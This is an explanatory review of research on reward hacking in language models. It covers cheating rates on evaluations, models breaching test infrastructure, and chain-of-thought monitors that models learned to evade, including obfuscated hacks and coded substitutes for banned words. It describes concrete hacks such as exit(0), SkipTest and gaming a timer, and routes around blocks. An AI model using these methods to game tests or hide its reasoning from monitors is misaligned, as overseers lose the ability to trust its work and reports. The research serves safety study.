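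GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If each of the other models had about as many runs, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

AISI had accidentally made one test impossible to solve. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The consequences were worse in a later test, in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%).

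In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to their tests. OpenAI then built an evaluation to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

A few of these figures are easier to interpret side by side, along with one that Rogero quotes from METR's tests in early 2026 on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks:

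| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST (2025) | o3 | 0.7% |
| METR, RE-Bench (2025) | o3 | About 30% |
| METR, early MirrorCode (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% |
| AISI, hacking skill (2026) | Five models | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| OpenAI, going beyond the target (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| OpenAI, going beyond the target (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The rows use different tasks and definitions, so they don't show a trend from 0.7% up to 80% and back down to zero. Comparisons on the same test are more useful. METR's results suggest that cheating had not declined by June 2026, since Sol set a record for cheating on METR's setup. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. Astra's result is a large improvement over Sol's on the same test, but this is only one test, and the developer designed it.

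METR had warned in its report on Sol that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. This does not directly affect the 0% figure, which measures actions, but it makes it harder to tell whether Astra accepted the limit or recognised that it was being tested.

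A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic based this finding on the model's internal activity as well as its text. The post argues that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

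### Whether more capable models hack more

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. The studies that Rogero reviews disagree with each other. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which measures whether models exploit test cases, found the same overall pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, which measures hacking in long coding tasks, found less hacking among more capable models.

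These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, who kept the faulty reward fixed and changed only the agent. The commercial models that evaluators compare differ in their training tasks, rewards and safety training as well as in capability. AISI thinks these training differences probably explain much of the variation it saw.

Capability has opposite effects on the incentive to hack, because a stronger model can find and carry out more exploits but can also solve more problems honestly. In the earlier worked example, a high enough honest pass rate removed the advantage of hacking. Consistent with this, Wong, Engels and Nanda found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026).

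The evidence is clearer that capability changes the kind of reward hacking. An agent that steers a boat in circles around a lagoon only needs to repeat a movement it found by chance, while o3 had to understand how a scoring program stored its answers. *Reward Hacking*, an online reference page, describes a case where Claude Mythos Preview had to speed up training code. The model noticed that the timer did not cover one function and moved all the computation into it.

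More capable models can also look for another way to cheat when developers block the first. Rogero reports that when the team behind the Chinese model Qwen blocked certain GitHub actions that its agents had been using to cheat, the agents tried to get round the block with other commands. This is better evidence for such displacement than most of the older catalogued examples provide.

As with small agents, more optimisation or capability can turn a tolerable reward into a harmful one, sometimes suddenly. This does not mean that each new generation of models will hack more often. Whether they do depends on which behaviour training rewards, how often honest work succeeds, and whether the model can reach an exploit with a higher reward.

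### Models that can recognise a hack

METR points out that older agents could hack without understanding what their designers wanted. The boat-racing agent, for example, had no general knowledge of boats or races. Language models can explain what a user wants, say that cheating would be wrong, and cheat anyway. After o3 had planned one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably judged that its hacks were in line with what users wanted.

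METR then tried adding instructions to a task on which o3 often hacked. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to hack:

| Added instruction | Planned a hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| This will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

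With 20 runs, 80% and 70% differ by only two runs, so the experiment can't show that any of the instructions helped. If o3 had hacked because it misunderstood the task, a clearer instruction should have made more difference. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

When AISI asked other models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed. AISI thinks some of this may be genuine misunderstanding, but it also found cases in which a model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

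A model that can represent what its user wants can also represent what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls behaviour reward-seeking when it depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. In one example, a version of a model from late in training was asked for a random odd number, but it answered 4 after stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

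Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may have learned to skip difficult tests automatically, without representing the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

To measure reward-seeking, the researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that graders rewarded a certain coding style $f$ while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies used the style:

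$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

The gap ranges from 100 points for a model that always follows the grader to −100 for one that always follows the other authority, and it is zero if a model uses the style equally often in both cases. Using two copies matters because reading about a style might make a model use it more, regardless of who is said to prefer it.

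Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, including in a test where it had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

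As a check, the researchers measured a model before and after training it to reward hack, and its gap rose from 33 to 86 points. A second model's gap rose far less, but that model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. The o3 run used reinforcement learning for capability without safety training, so a released model could behave differently.

Learning one hack may also make other misbehaviour more likely. Denison and colleagues (2024) studied whether simple gaming generalises to tampering with the reward itself, and Wong and colleagues cite that study as evidence that models move from simple hacks to complex ones. To test for wider effects, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about reward hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training runs. The model learned to hack and, according to Rogero's summary, also deceived, interfered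 with monitors and sabotaged safety research much more often. Later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

The researchers had told the model about the hacks beforehand, so their experiment does not show how often this would happen in ordinary training. Wong and colleagues warn that such preparation may affect how well results transfer to other settings.

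MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Rogero notes that researchers do not fully understand why the method works and have found gaps in it. One plausible explanation is that training a model to hack against its instructions also teaches it to disregard what people want, and that giving it permission to hack prevents this. If so, the effect depends on the model being able to recognise a hack as unwanted, an ability the boat-racing agent never had.

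## OpenAI's 2025 experiment on penalising reasoning about cheating

A model often writes about a hack before using it, and its developers can read what it writes. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they had used a model's chain of thought to catch it cheating. When they penalised another model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, which was the first demonstration of obfuscated reward hacking.

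### Two hacks that worked almost everywhere

OpenAI found the cheating while training a frontier model in the same class as its o1 and o3-mini. Each task gave the model a partly finished code repository and told it to make all the unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) pass. The model alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions such as opening or editing files. OpenAI reported discovering two hacks that affected nearly all of the training environments.

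One way the model cheated was to end the program early with the command exit(0). By convention, an exit code of 0 means a program finished without errors, so the model got credit for tests that never ran. The other was to raise SkipTest, a signal that tells Python's testing software to skip a test. Programmers use both for ordinary purposes, and neither requires any progress on the task.

Other hacks were specific to particular tasks. In one example that thezvi collects from the study, the model decompiled leftover files that contained the solution. In another task, it could not see the tests, so it wrote code to search the repository for the test file at run time and find the value the test required.

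Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, as a monitor. It caught 95% of the two widespread hacks when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions. Precision, the share of flagged runs that contained a hack, was similar, at 77% and 81% respectively. The actions-only monitor caught hardly any hacks that the other missed.

These figures cover two hacks that the team already knew about. They don't measure how often the monitor would catch a hack that nobody had noticed, or one that the model did not write about.

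Each hack spread quickly during training until the team noticed it and fixed the bug that allowed it. The hacking rate then collapsed. The monitor was used only to help people find faults in the environments. Its verdicts did not affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by writing its reasoning differently.

### Adding the monitor to the reward

Baker and colleagues next tested whether using the monitor to discourage cheating directly would work. They trained a weaker model on coding tasks where it could write the missing code or edit the tests that would grade it so that they passed without it. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the edited tests passed but the original tests failed once restored. This made the task a honeypot environment, because they could measure cheating without relying on the monitor.

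The researchers compared two training runs. The baseline model earned its reward by passing the tests. The penalised model had to pass the tests without being flagged by the monitor, as in the earlier worked example. This time the monitor read only the chain of thought, because the researchers wanted to study the effect of grading the reasoning by itself.

The penalised model cheated less than the baseline and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated often, and the monitor's recall, the share of cheating it detected, fell to almost zero.

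The fall in recall matters because developers outside an experiment may have no measure of cheating other than the monitor. In an invented example, the baseline model cheats in 60 of 100 runs and the monitor catches 57 of those 60, while the penalised model cheats in 40 of 100 runs and the monitor catches one. Cheating has fallen by a third, but developers who rely on the monitor would think it had nearly disappeared.

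OpenAI published one transcript from each model. The baseline model wrote that it could skip all the tests by adding a function to a configuration file, and then added the function. The penalised model wrote at length about a counter in the program that seemed to increase at the wrong moment. It discussed several possible causes and ended with a plan to fix the counter, "or test adapted to behavior". It then deleted the check on the counter and added a line that does nothing.

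### Discarding flagged attempts instead

Developers can also use a monitor without training against it. In rejection sampling, they discard any attempt that the monitor flags and let the model try again. Baker and colleagues applied this to the baseline model, allowing up to 32 attempts, and compared the results with those of the penalised model.

The cost of this method depends on how often the monitor raises a flag. If it flags a share $f$ of attempts, and each attempt is independent, then the chance that all 32 fail and the average number of attempts are

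$$f^{32} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-f^{32}}{1-f}$$

| Share of attempts flagged | Average attempts needed | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | Almost none |
| 90% | 9.7 | 3% |
| 99% | 27.5 | 73% |

The baseline cheated more as training went on, so rejection sampling would have become more expensive as the model got worse.

It also lets through whatever the monitor misses. Suppose that 90 of 100 attempts are hacks, and that the monitor flags 95% of the hacks and 5% of the honest attempts. On average, 4.5 hacks and 9.5 honest attempts get through, so nearly a third of the accepted answers are hacks. That is far below the original 90%, but may be higher than one might expect from a monitor that catches 95% of hacks.

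For roughly the first quarter of training, penalising the reasoning worked better than leaving it alone, as the model became more capable and did not hack more than the baseline. After that, it began to hide its hacks from the monitor. One would expect this order if hidden hacks are rare at first and take time to be found and strengthened in training.

In principle, developers could apply the penalty for a while and stop before the hiding starts. Baker and colleagues could see when it started because they had the original tests to check against. Without such a check, developers could not tell when the hiding started, because the number of flags from the monitor would keep falling before and after it did. For this reason, OpenAI advised "extreme caution", though it accepted that light pressure can produce a better-behaved model.

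Rejection sampling has no such turning point because it does not change the model. A model that plans its hacks openly will keep doing so, and a better monitor could later catch some hacks that the current one missed.

### Did the model learn to fool the monitor?

Baker and colleagues regard the obfuscation as a new form of reward hacking. The model wrote harmless-looking reasoning and earned the reward for a clean verdict without fulfilling that reward's purpose. It was already gaming one proxy, the tests, and the verdict became a second.

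A more modest explanation is that training only removed the model's remarks about cheating. A coding model can probably make a test pass by deleting its check without writing a plan, because the change takes one line. On this account, the baseline model made such remarks out of habit, and the hacking continued after the penalty removed them because it had never depended on them. The study's summary, which thezvi quotes, is compatible with this, since it describes hacks that the model "did not explicitly reason about".

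OpenAI's later work makes the modest explanation more plausible. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested models on tasks that they could not complete because tools failed or essential information was missing. Some models falsely claimed to have done the work, and their reasoning did not reveal the lie, probably because a lie that simple needs no planning.

Both accounts fit the definition of obfuscated reward hacking, and neither requires the model to intend to deceive. They lead to different predictions about harder cheating, where the model needs a written plan. If training only removed words, such a hack should either stay visible or disappear under the penalty. If the model learned to satisfy the monitor by whatever means worked, it might also learn to disguise the plan.

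The published transcript doesn't settle this, and it is a single example chosen to illustrate the result. The phrase about adapting the test vaguely describes what the model went on to do, so the plan was not entirely missing. The phrase might be a euphemism that survived because the monitor did not detect it, or it might equally be one of several ideas the model listed before acting, with the long discussion of the counter being a real attempt to find the bug.

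Three further tests would help. The simplest is to make the penalised model act without writing any reasoning and see how often it still cheats. If it cheats about as often, it did not need the written reasoning to cheat. A large fall would suggest that the reasoning was helping it cheat, although the model might also behave differently because the situation was unfamiliar.

Another test is to have a second model reword the reasoning before the first model acts on it. Rewording should preserve a plain description of a bug but destroy a coded message that depends on particular words. If cheating fell sharply after rewording, it would be unlikely that the model had simply left the cheating out of its reasoning.

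The most informative test would use a hack that the model cannot carry out without planning it in writing. Researchers would first have to show that the hack itself needs the plan, and they could easily mistake evidence that the task needs reasoning for evidence that the hack does. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that needs its reasoning to understand a hard coding task and to realise that it can't solve it. The model may then hard-code the expected answers, which needs no further thought, so its chain of thought could still leave out the hack.

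Bürger and colleagues found a similar gap in medical diagnosis. They chose cases in which the model almost never reached the answer without a chain of thought, with a probability below 1%. They then compared how often it gave the correct diagnosis with and without one detail about the patient. If those rates are $p_1$ and $p_0$, the detail must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

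$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, $R$ is 20%. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on one difficult task, but the models almost never mentioned this influence. Nobody had trained them to hide it for the experiment. The reasoning was necessary, but the patient's sex could affect the answer without the models saying so.

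They expect monitoring to work when a behaviour needs a long enough run of consecutive steps devoted to it, as a complicated hack would. But they exclude models trained under direct pressure on their reasoning, so their hypothesis does not predict how OpenAI's penalty would affect such a hack.

A measure from Anwar and colleagues could also help. They sample several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. For each output, they calculate the probability $p_{\text{own}}$ that the model gives it after its own chain of thought, and the average probability $p_{\text{group}}$ that the model gives it across all the chains of thought in the group. The measure is

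$$\frac{1}{L}\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{group}}}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens. If a hack is equally likely after every chain of thought in the group, the measure is zero, which is what one would expect if the model decided to cheat without using the text. A clearly positive value for hacks that the monitor missed would mean that the text contained information about them that the monitor could not use. It would not prove that the text contained a hidden plan, because reasoning that merely names the right file also makes an edit to that file more likely.

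### A monitor that could not see the edit

OpenAI states that this kind of hacking was possible only because the monitor saw the model's reasoning and not its actions. In the published example, the model's edit clearly deleted the check, so a monitor with access to the edit would have had a good chance of flagging it, regardless of what was in the reasoning.

Showing the monitor the actions as well might not remove the incentive to hide. In the earlier worked example, honest work passed 35% of the time and the monitor flagged 5% of it by mistake. If the monitor also caught 60% of silent hacks, as the monitor of actions did with the frontier model's hacks, a silent hack would be rewarded more often than honest work whenever it passed more than about 83% of the time. Changing a test so that it always passes would exceed that threshold. The 60% comes from a different model and different hacks,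 so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a monitor that sees the actions and catches only some of the hacks would not be enough on tasks this easy to cheat on.

The hacks were also simple. OpenAI showed that a model can stop writing about a one-line edit and still make it, but not that it can hide a plan with many dependent steps, which is the case that matters most for monitoring dangerous behaviour.

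These results all came from one laboratory, whose models and training methods outsiders could not examine. Researchers elsewhere have since repeated the experiment on open models, and OpenAI's own follow-up suggests that the effect of penalising reasoning varies. In that study, Guan and colleagues trained models about the size of o4-mini to obfuscate their reasoning, using a much broader range of tasks. They rewarded one model for writing reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became drastically shorter, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

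Guan and colleagues penalised another model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Its monitorability fell slightly, and in only one of 13 evaluations, a set of impossible coding tasks, so the penalty did not make the model hide its reasoning in general. They suspect the effect was small because the penalised topics seldom came up in training, which gave the model little opportunity to learn from the penalty. They did not vary the settings systematically and make no strong claims about these runs.

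### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

OpenAI recommended that developers of frontier models avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought, at least until researchers understand the effects better. Under this recommendation, developers can still read the reasoning and reward the result, but they should not reward or punish the model for what the reasoning contains.

The developers lost their best means of catching the penalised model cheating, whether it had learned to fool the monitor or had just stopped writing certain words. The penalty led to a modest improvement in honest work, but OpenAI judged that this was probably not worth the loss.

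In OpenAI's experiment, though, the unpenalised model solved fewer tasks honestly and cheated more than the penalised one. Developers who follow the advice and leave the reasoning alone have to deal with cheating in other ways, such as fixing the environments one bug at a time. They also can't train the model to make its reasoning shorter, clearer or less offensive, even though longer reasoning costs more to produce and users like to see the reasoning. OpenAI suggested showing users a summary or a cleaned-up version written by a separate model, which developers can grade without affecting the original reasoning.

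The monitorability tax is what developers give up to keep a model easy to monitor. OpenAI measured one form of it in its December 2025 study. The company trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by a factor of up to about a hundred, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. It compared how easy the models were to monitor at equal levels of ability.

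A large model that reasons briefly can often be replaced by a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model does more of its thinking in text, so a monitor can predict its behaviour better, but it needs more computing power to answer each question. Using that extra power on the large model instead would give slightly better answers, but the model would be harder to monitor. OpenAI calls both the extra computing power and the small loss of ability the "monitorability tax".

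The study suggests that the tax can be low, but it covered only one training run per model and tested ability on mathematics, science and coding. It also measured the ability lost by choosing a more readable model. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for what is lost by giving up a penalty on bad reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues accept that developers may sometimes lose too much by leaving a model's reasoning ungraded. Grading it could conceivably teach models to reason more safely, and it could help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They think developers could reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so greatly improved a model's behaviour and made monitoring only slightly worse. But developers might be relying on that monitoring to judge whether behaviour had improved.

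Reasoning can also come under pressure when developers don't grade it. When they use a monitor to find faulty environments, they fix the faults that the model writes about and miss the ones it exploits without mentioning them. Over many training runs, this could favour hacks that the model doesn't mention, even though no reward depends on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues expected the effect to be very slight and had not found evidence of it. Some developers have since discovered that they had accidentally graded the reasoning of released models.

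Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, raised a more basic objection. He agreed that developers should probably not optimise against the chain of thought but worried that people would treat this as a cure-all. He argued that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its chain of thought even if nobody had ever penalised the model for revealing it.

Anwar and colleagues propose going further than protecting the reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor, until the monitor caught only 1.4% of its hacks. They then trained it further, rewarding it according to their measure of how well its reasoning predicts its output. To discourage it from inventing a private code, they also penalised it for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

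| Model | Hacks caught | Honest work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Longer reasoning explains little of the gain, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks by a model that was rewarded simply for writing more and whose reasoning was about as long. Even after the full treatment, the monitor still missed most hacks. Some of the improvement may have come from the model switching to different behaviour rather than describing the old behaviour more openly.

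This training puts pressure on the chain of thought, which a strict reading of OpenAI's advice would forbid. But it doesn't use a monitor's output or a list of forbidden thoughts, so the model cannot raise its reward just by avoiding the words a particular monitor flags.

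## Repetitions on open models, grading the reasoning or only the answer

OpenAI's experiment used models and training code that outsiders could not inspect. Researchers elsewhere have since looked for the same effect in smaller, downloadable models. They found that the reasoning stopped revealing hacks when the reward penalised it, as OpenAI's did. In some models, this also happened when the reward penalised only the answer, or nothing at all. Developers who follow OpenAI's advice not to grade the reasoning could therefore still miss some hacks.

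### Two honeypots and a probe

The most direct repetition is *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It trained open models in two honeypot environments, with a reward that depended on both the task and a chain-of-thought monitor. One environment used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of short Python exercises that a model can either solve or cheat on. The other used a version of the Largest Island puzzle in which only a hack could earn the reward. In both, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept hacking.

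In Largest Island, honest work earned no reward, so once the monitor penalised open cheating, only silent cheating still earned any. The programming exercises are a better test because a model could have stopped cheating and still earned reward.

The researchers also applied probes to the model's internal activity while it wrote its reasoning. The probes still had high recall after the model had learned to fool the monitor, so the network held information about the hack even when its reasoning did not mention it. Wen and colleagues had less success with a probe on programs that misled human raters, perhaps because a deliberate shortcut is easier to detect inside a network than an ordinary mistake.

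Recall alone doesn't show how useful such a probe would be, since a probe that flags every attempt has perfect recall. The reward in this experiment also did not depend on the probes. If developers trained the model against a probe's output, that output would become another proxy for the model to game.

### Banned words and their substitutes

A model can easily stop mentioning a one-line hack, but it is harder to stop using words it needs to solve the problem. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested the harder case on three tasks in which nothing counted as cheating. The models solved ordinary problems and lost reward whenever their reasoning contained certain words or symbols.

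In two of the tasks the reward for a correct, properly formatted answer was

$$r = 1 - \left(1 - e^{-kn}\right)$$

where $n$ counts the banned items in the reasoning and $k$ sets how quickly the penalty grows. With the value of 0.2 used for arithmetic, one banned item costs 0.18 and five cost 0.63, but no number of them can cost more than 1. Cutting the count from one to zero saves far more than cutting it from 20 to 19, so the model had a good reason to remove the last few. Very short responses lost a further 2 points, which stopped the model from escaping the penalty by writing no reasoning.

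In the arithmetic task, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had to multiply two large numbers. When the researchers banned the usual multiplication sign, the model learned to use a word instead. When they banned that word and several others, it found another symbol. They then asked a language model for alternatives and banned about 70 of them, but the Qwen model found one that was not on the list. It used the same method of multiplication throughout.

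For the second task, the researchers told the model which side of a coin was facing up and whether each later flip landed on the same side as the one before. The model had to work out the final side without naming either side in its reasoning. It learned to use a pair of arbitrary letters instead.

To test whether the model relied on the letters, the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning and included one of the letters, regardless of the coin's real state. If the model relied on the letter, it should be wrong about half the time.

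| Start of the reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Written by the model | 98% |
| Supplied, without a letter | 98% |
| Supplied, with one letter | 56% |
| Supplied, with the other letter | 55% |

The model therefore needed the written letters to reach its answers. But it found this solution in only one of three six-hour training runs. It learned faster when the prompt suggested a code, or when the researchers added successful examples to the training data. The model mostly struggled to find the strategy, as one would expect if training can only strengthen what a model already tries. It had little reason to try a particular pair of letters, whereas a multiplication sign has many familiar substitutes.

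The third task tested whether substitution spreads to words that nobody had penalised. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and lost reward for writing the characters' names in its reasoning. The researchers kept some names out of training. As training went on, the model increasingly replaced both the penalised names and the unseen ones with initials, nicknames or general nouns. Its task score dipped when it had almost stopped using names, and recovered as it used the substitutes more.

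This generalisation is less surprising given that a single habit of avoiding full names would cover every name. Still, penalising a few names changed how the model wrote about names in general. Skaf and colleagues worry that banning something trivial, such as swearing, could teach a model to avoid a broader range of revealing language. Their experiment doesn't test that, because names are an unusually well-defined class.

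The story task also gives weaker evidence that the model needed its substitutes, because the model had done reasonably well before training and the researchers tested this need directly only on the coin task. Some substitutes muddled the reasoning. In one example, the model replaced a character's name with another and then treated the new name as a typo.

The monitor in all three tasks was a list of banned text, and any reader would probably have followed most of the reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) also notes that the models avoided the flagged words but did not hide their reasoning inside innocent text.

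### When the reward ignores the reasoning

Both experiments penalised something in the reasoning. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) also trained models whose reward did not depend on the reasoning. The paper first appeared in February, and its October revision added further tests.

They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to measure how closely a model's reasoning is connected to its output. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time and "no" the other half. If its reasoning always makes clear which answer is coming, a reader has no uncertainty left, and the mutual information is one bit. If the same kinds of reasoning come before both answers equally often, the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if the model always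 answers "yes", because there was no uncertainty to remove.

For a prompt $X$, a chain of thought $Z$ and an output $O$, the definition is

$$I(O;Z\mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(O\mid Z,X)}{\pi(O\mid X)}\right]$$

The same fraction underlies the measure that Anwar and colleagues used to retrain a model that evaded its monitor, but here the average covers all the reasoning the model might have written. They estimated that average from 16 chains of thought per prompt. These include the output's own chain of thought, so the fraction can't exceed 16, and the estimate can't exceed $\log 16$, or about 2.8, before they divide it by the output's length.

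Mutual information also limits what a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning. Let $Y$ be the property that developers care about, such as whether the output is a hack, and let $\delta$ be the improvement in an ideal monitor's accuracy when it reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

If the reasoning carried 0.005 nats of information about hacking, even an ideal monitor could gain at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points.

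Reasoning can also be informative about the output without revealing the hack. Anwar and colleagues prove that the total information reasoning carries about the output is the sum of its information about $Y$ and its information about the rest of the output once $Y$ is known. A chain of thought might show how the program will name its variables, which adds to the total, without showing whether the program cheats. High mutual information between reasoning and output therefore does not guarantee that monitoring will work.

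The main experiments used Qwen models with 7 billion parameters and three flawed tasks. In the MBPP programming task, the model saw two of the three tests and earned its reward by passing those two, so it could hack by writing code that worked only for them. In the second task, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Any translation that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial one unrelated to the original statement.

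The researchers compared the flawed reward alone with a version that also penalised the model when a monitor reading its reasoning flagged a suspected hack. They also trained models on a corrected version that rewarded only genuine solutions, for reference. The table includes a further version that adds a reward for mutual information.

| Task and reward | Hacking | Monitor correct | Genuine success | Mutual information (estimate) |
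|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flawed reward | 95.7% | 92.5% | 3.3% | 0.002 |
| + monitor penalty | 72.0% | 28.5% | 25.4% | 0.004 |
| + penalty and information reward | 11.9% | 88.9% | 71.2% | 0.030 |
| Corrected reward | 7.0% | 92.1% | 78.3% | 0.015 |
| Mathematics, flawed reward | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.6% | −0.116 |
| + monitor penalty | 96.9% | 6.4% | 1.4% | −0.160 |
| + penalty and information reward | 1.3% | 94.3% | 19.0% | 0.069 |
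| Corrected reward | 2.6% | 90.2% | 23.6% | −0.011 |
| Lean, flawed reward | 85.1% | 16.0% | 13.6% | 0.019 |
| + monitor penalty | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.023 |
| + penalty and information reward | 25.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% | 0.059 |
| Corrected reward | 7.2% | 78.7% | 34.1% | 0.019 |

With the flawed reward alone, the monitor missed most of the hacks in mathematics and Lean. The models wrote what looked like honest attempts, often with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. When the reasoning was penalised, the monitor missed even more. In Lean the penalty also raised the hacking rate, whereas OpenAI's penalty had lowered it.

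On the programming task, the model followed the same sequence that OpenAI saw. Under the penalty, it hacked less for about the first 400 training steps, then learned to evade the monitor and went back to hacking. Without the penalty, the monitor was right 92.5% of the time, but the model may not have described its hacks openly. The monitor was told to suspect any reasoning that did not outline a detailed general solution, so it would also flag reasoning that contained very little information.

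The mutual information estimates are less clear-cut than the monitor's results. Anwar and colleagues write that mutual information fell further under the penalty in all three tasks, but the final estimates are lower only in mathematics. In Lean, the flawed reward ended with the same estimate as the corrected one. Mutual information can't be negative, so the estimates below zero reflect estimation error. The best evidence that the reasoning became less useful is the number of hacks the monitor missed.

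Judging the reasoning by its quality could also have misled a reader. The researchers scored it on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales. In mathematics, the penalty raised the completeness score from 2.1 to 3.3, even though the monitor's accuracy fell from 32% to 6%. Legibility stayed near 4 with or without the penalty.

The way the researchers introduced the hacks may have made them easier to carry out silently. In the mathematics prompt, they told the model that negative answers would earn more reward. For the programming task, they first trained the model on examples of hacked code without reasoning. The results therefore can't show how often silent hacking would occur in ordinary training.

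In one repetition, the researchers used a different monitor, a Llama model, for the mathematics task and told it about the flaw in the checker. In two of three runs under the penalty, the model being trained mostly stayed honest. In the third, it hacked on nearly every problem and the monitor stopped catching it. The three runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so the outcome can depend heavily on chance.

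### Paying for informative reasoning

The mutual information reward gives the model extra credit when its own reasoning makes its output more predictable. If $\hat I$ is the estimate for one attempt, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{monitor}} + \min(a\hat I,\, b)$$

The number $a$ sets how quickly the extra credit grows, and $b$ sets its maximum. In the programming task $a$ was 20 and $b$ was 0.5, so the credit stopped growing once $\hat I$ reached 0.025 and was worth at most half as much as passing the tests. Researchers can calculate the credit without knowing which attempts are hacks.

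This reduced hacking in every task, from 72% to 12% in programming and from 97% to about 1% in mathematics. The fall in hacking is better evidence for the method than the rise in the monitor's accuracy. When only 1.3% of attempts are hacks, a monitor that labeled every attempt honest would be right 98.7% of the time, while the real monitor was right 94.3% of the time.

In Lean the reward only partly worked. A quarter of attempts were still hacks, and the monitor was right about half the time. A repetition with Google's Gemma model gave similar results, with 18% hacking and 51% monitor accuracy. All three main experiments ended with fewer genuine solutions than the corrected reward produced. When the researchers set $b$ too high for a smaller model in the programming task, the model wrote very simple reasoning and broken programs, because these were easy to predict.

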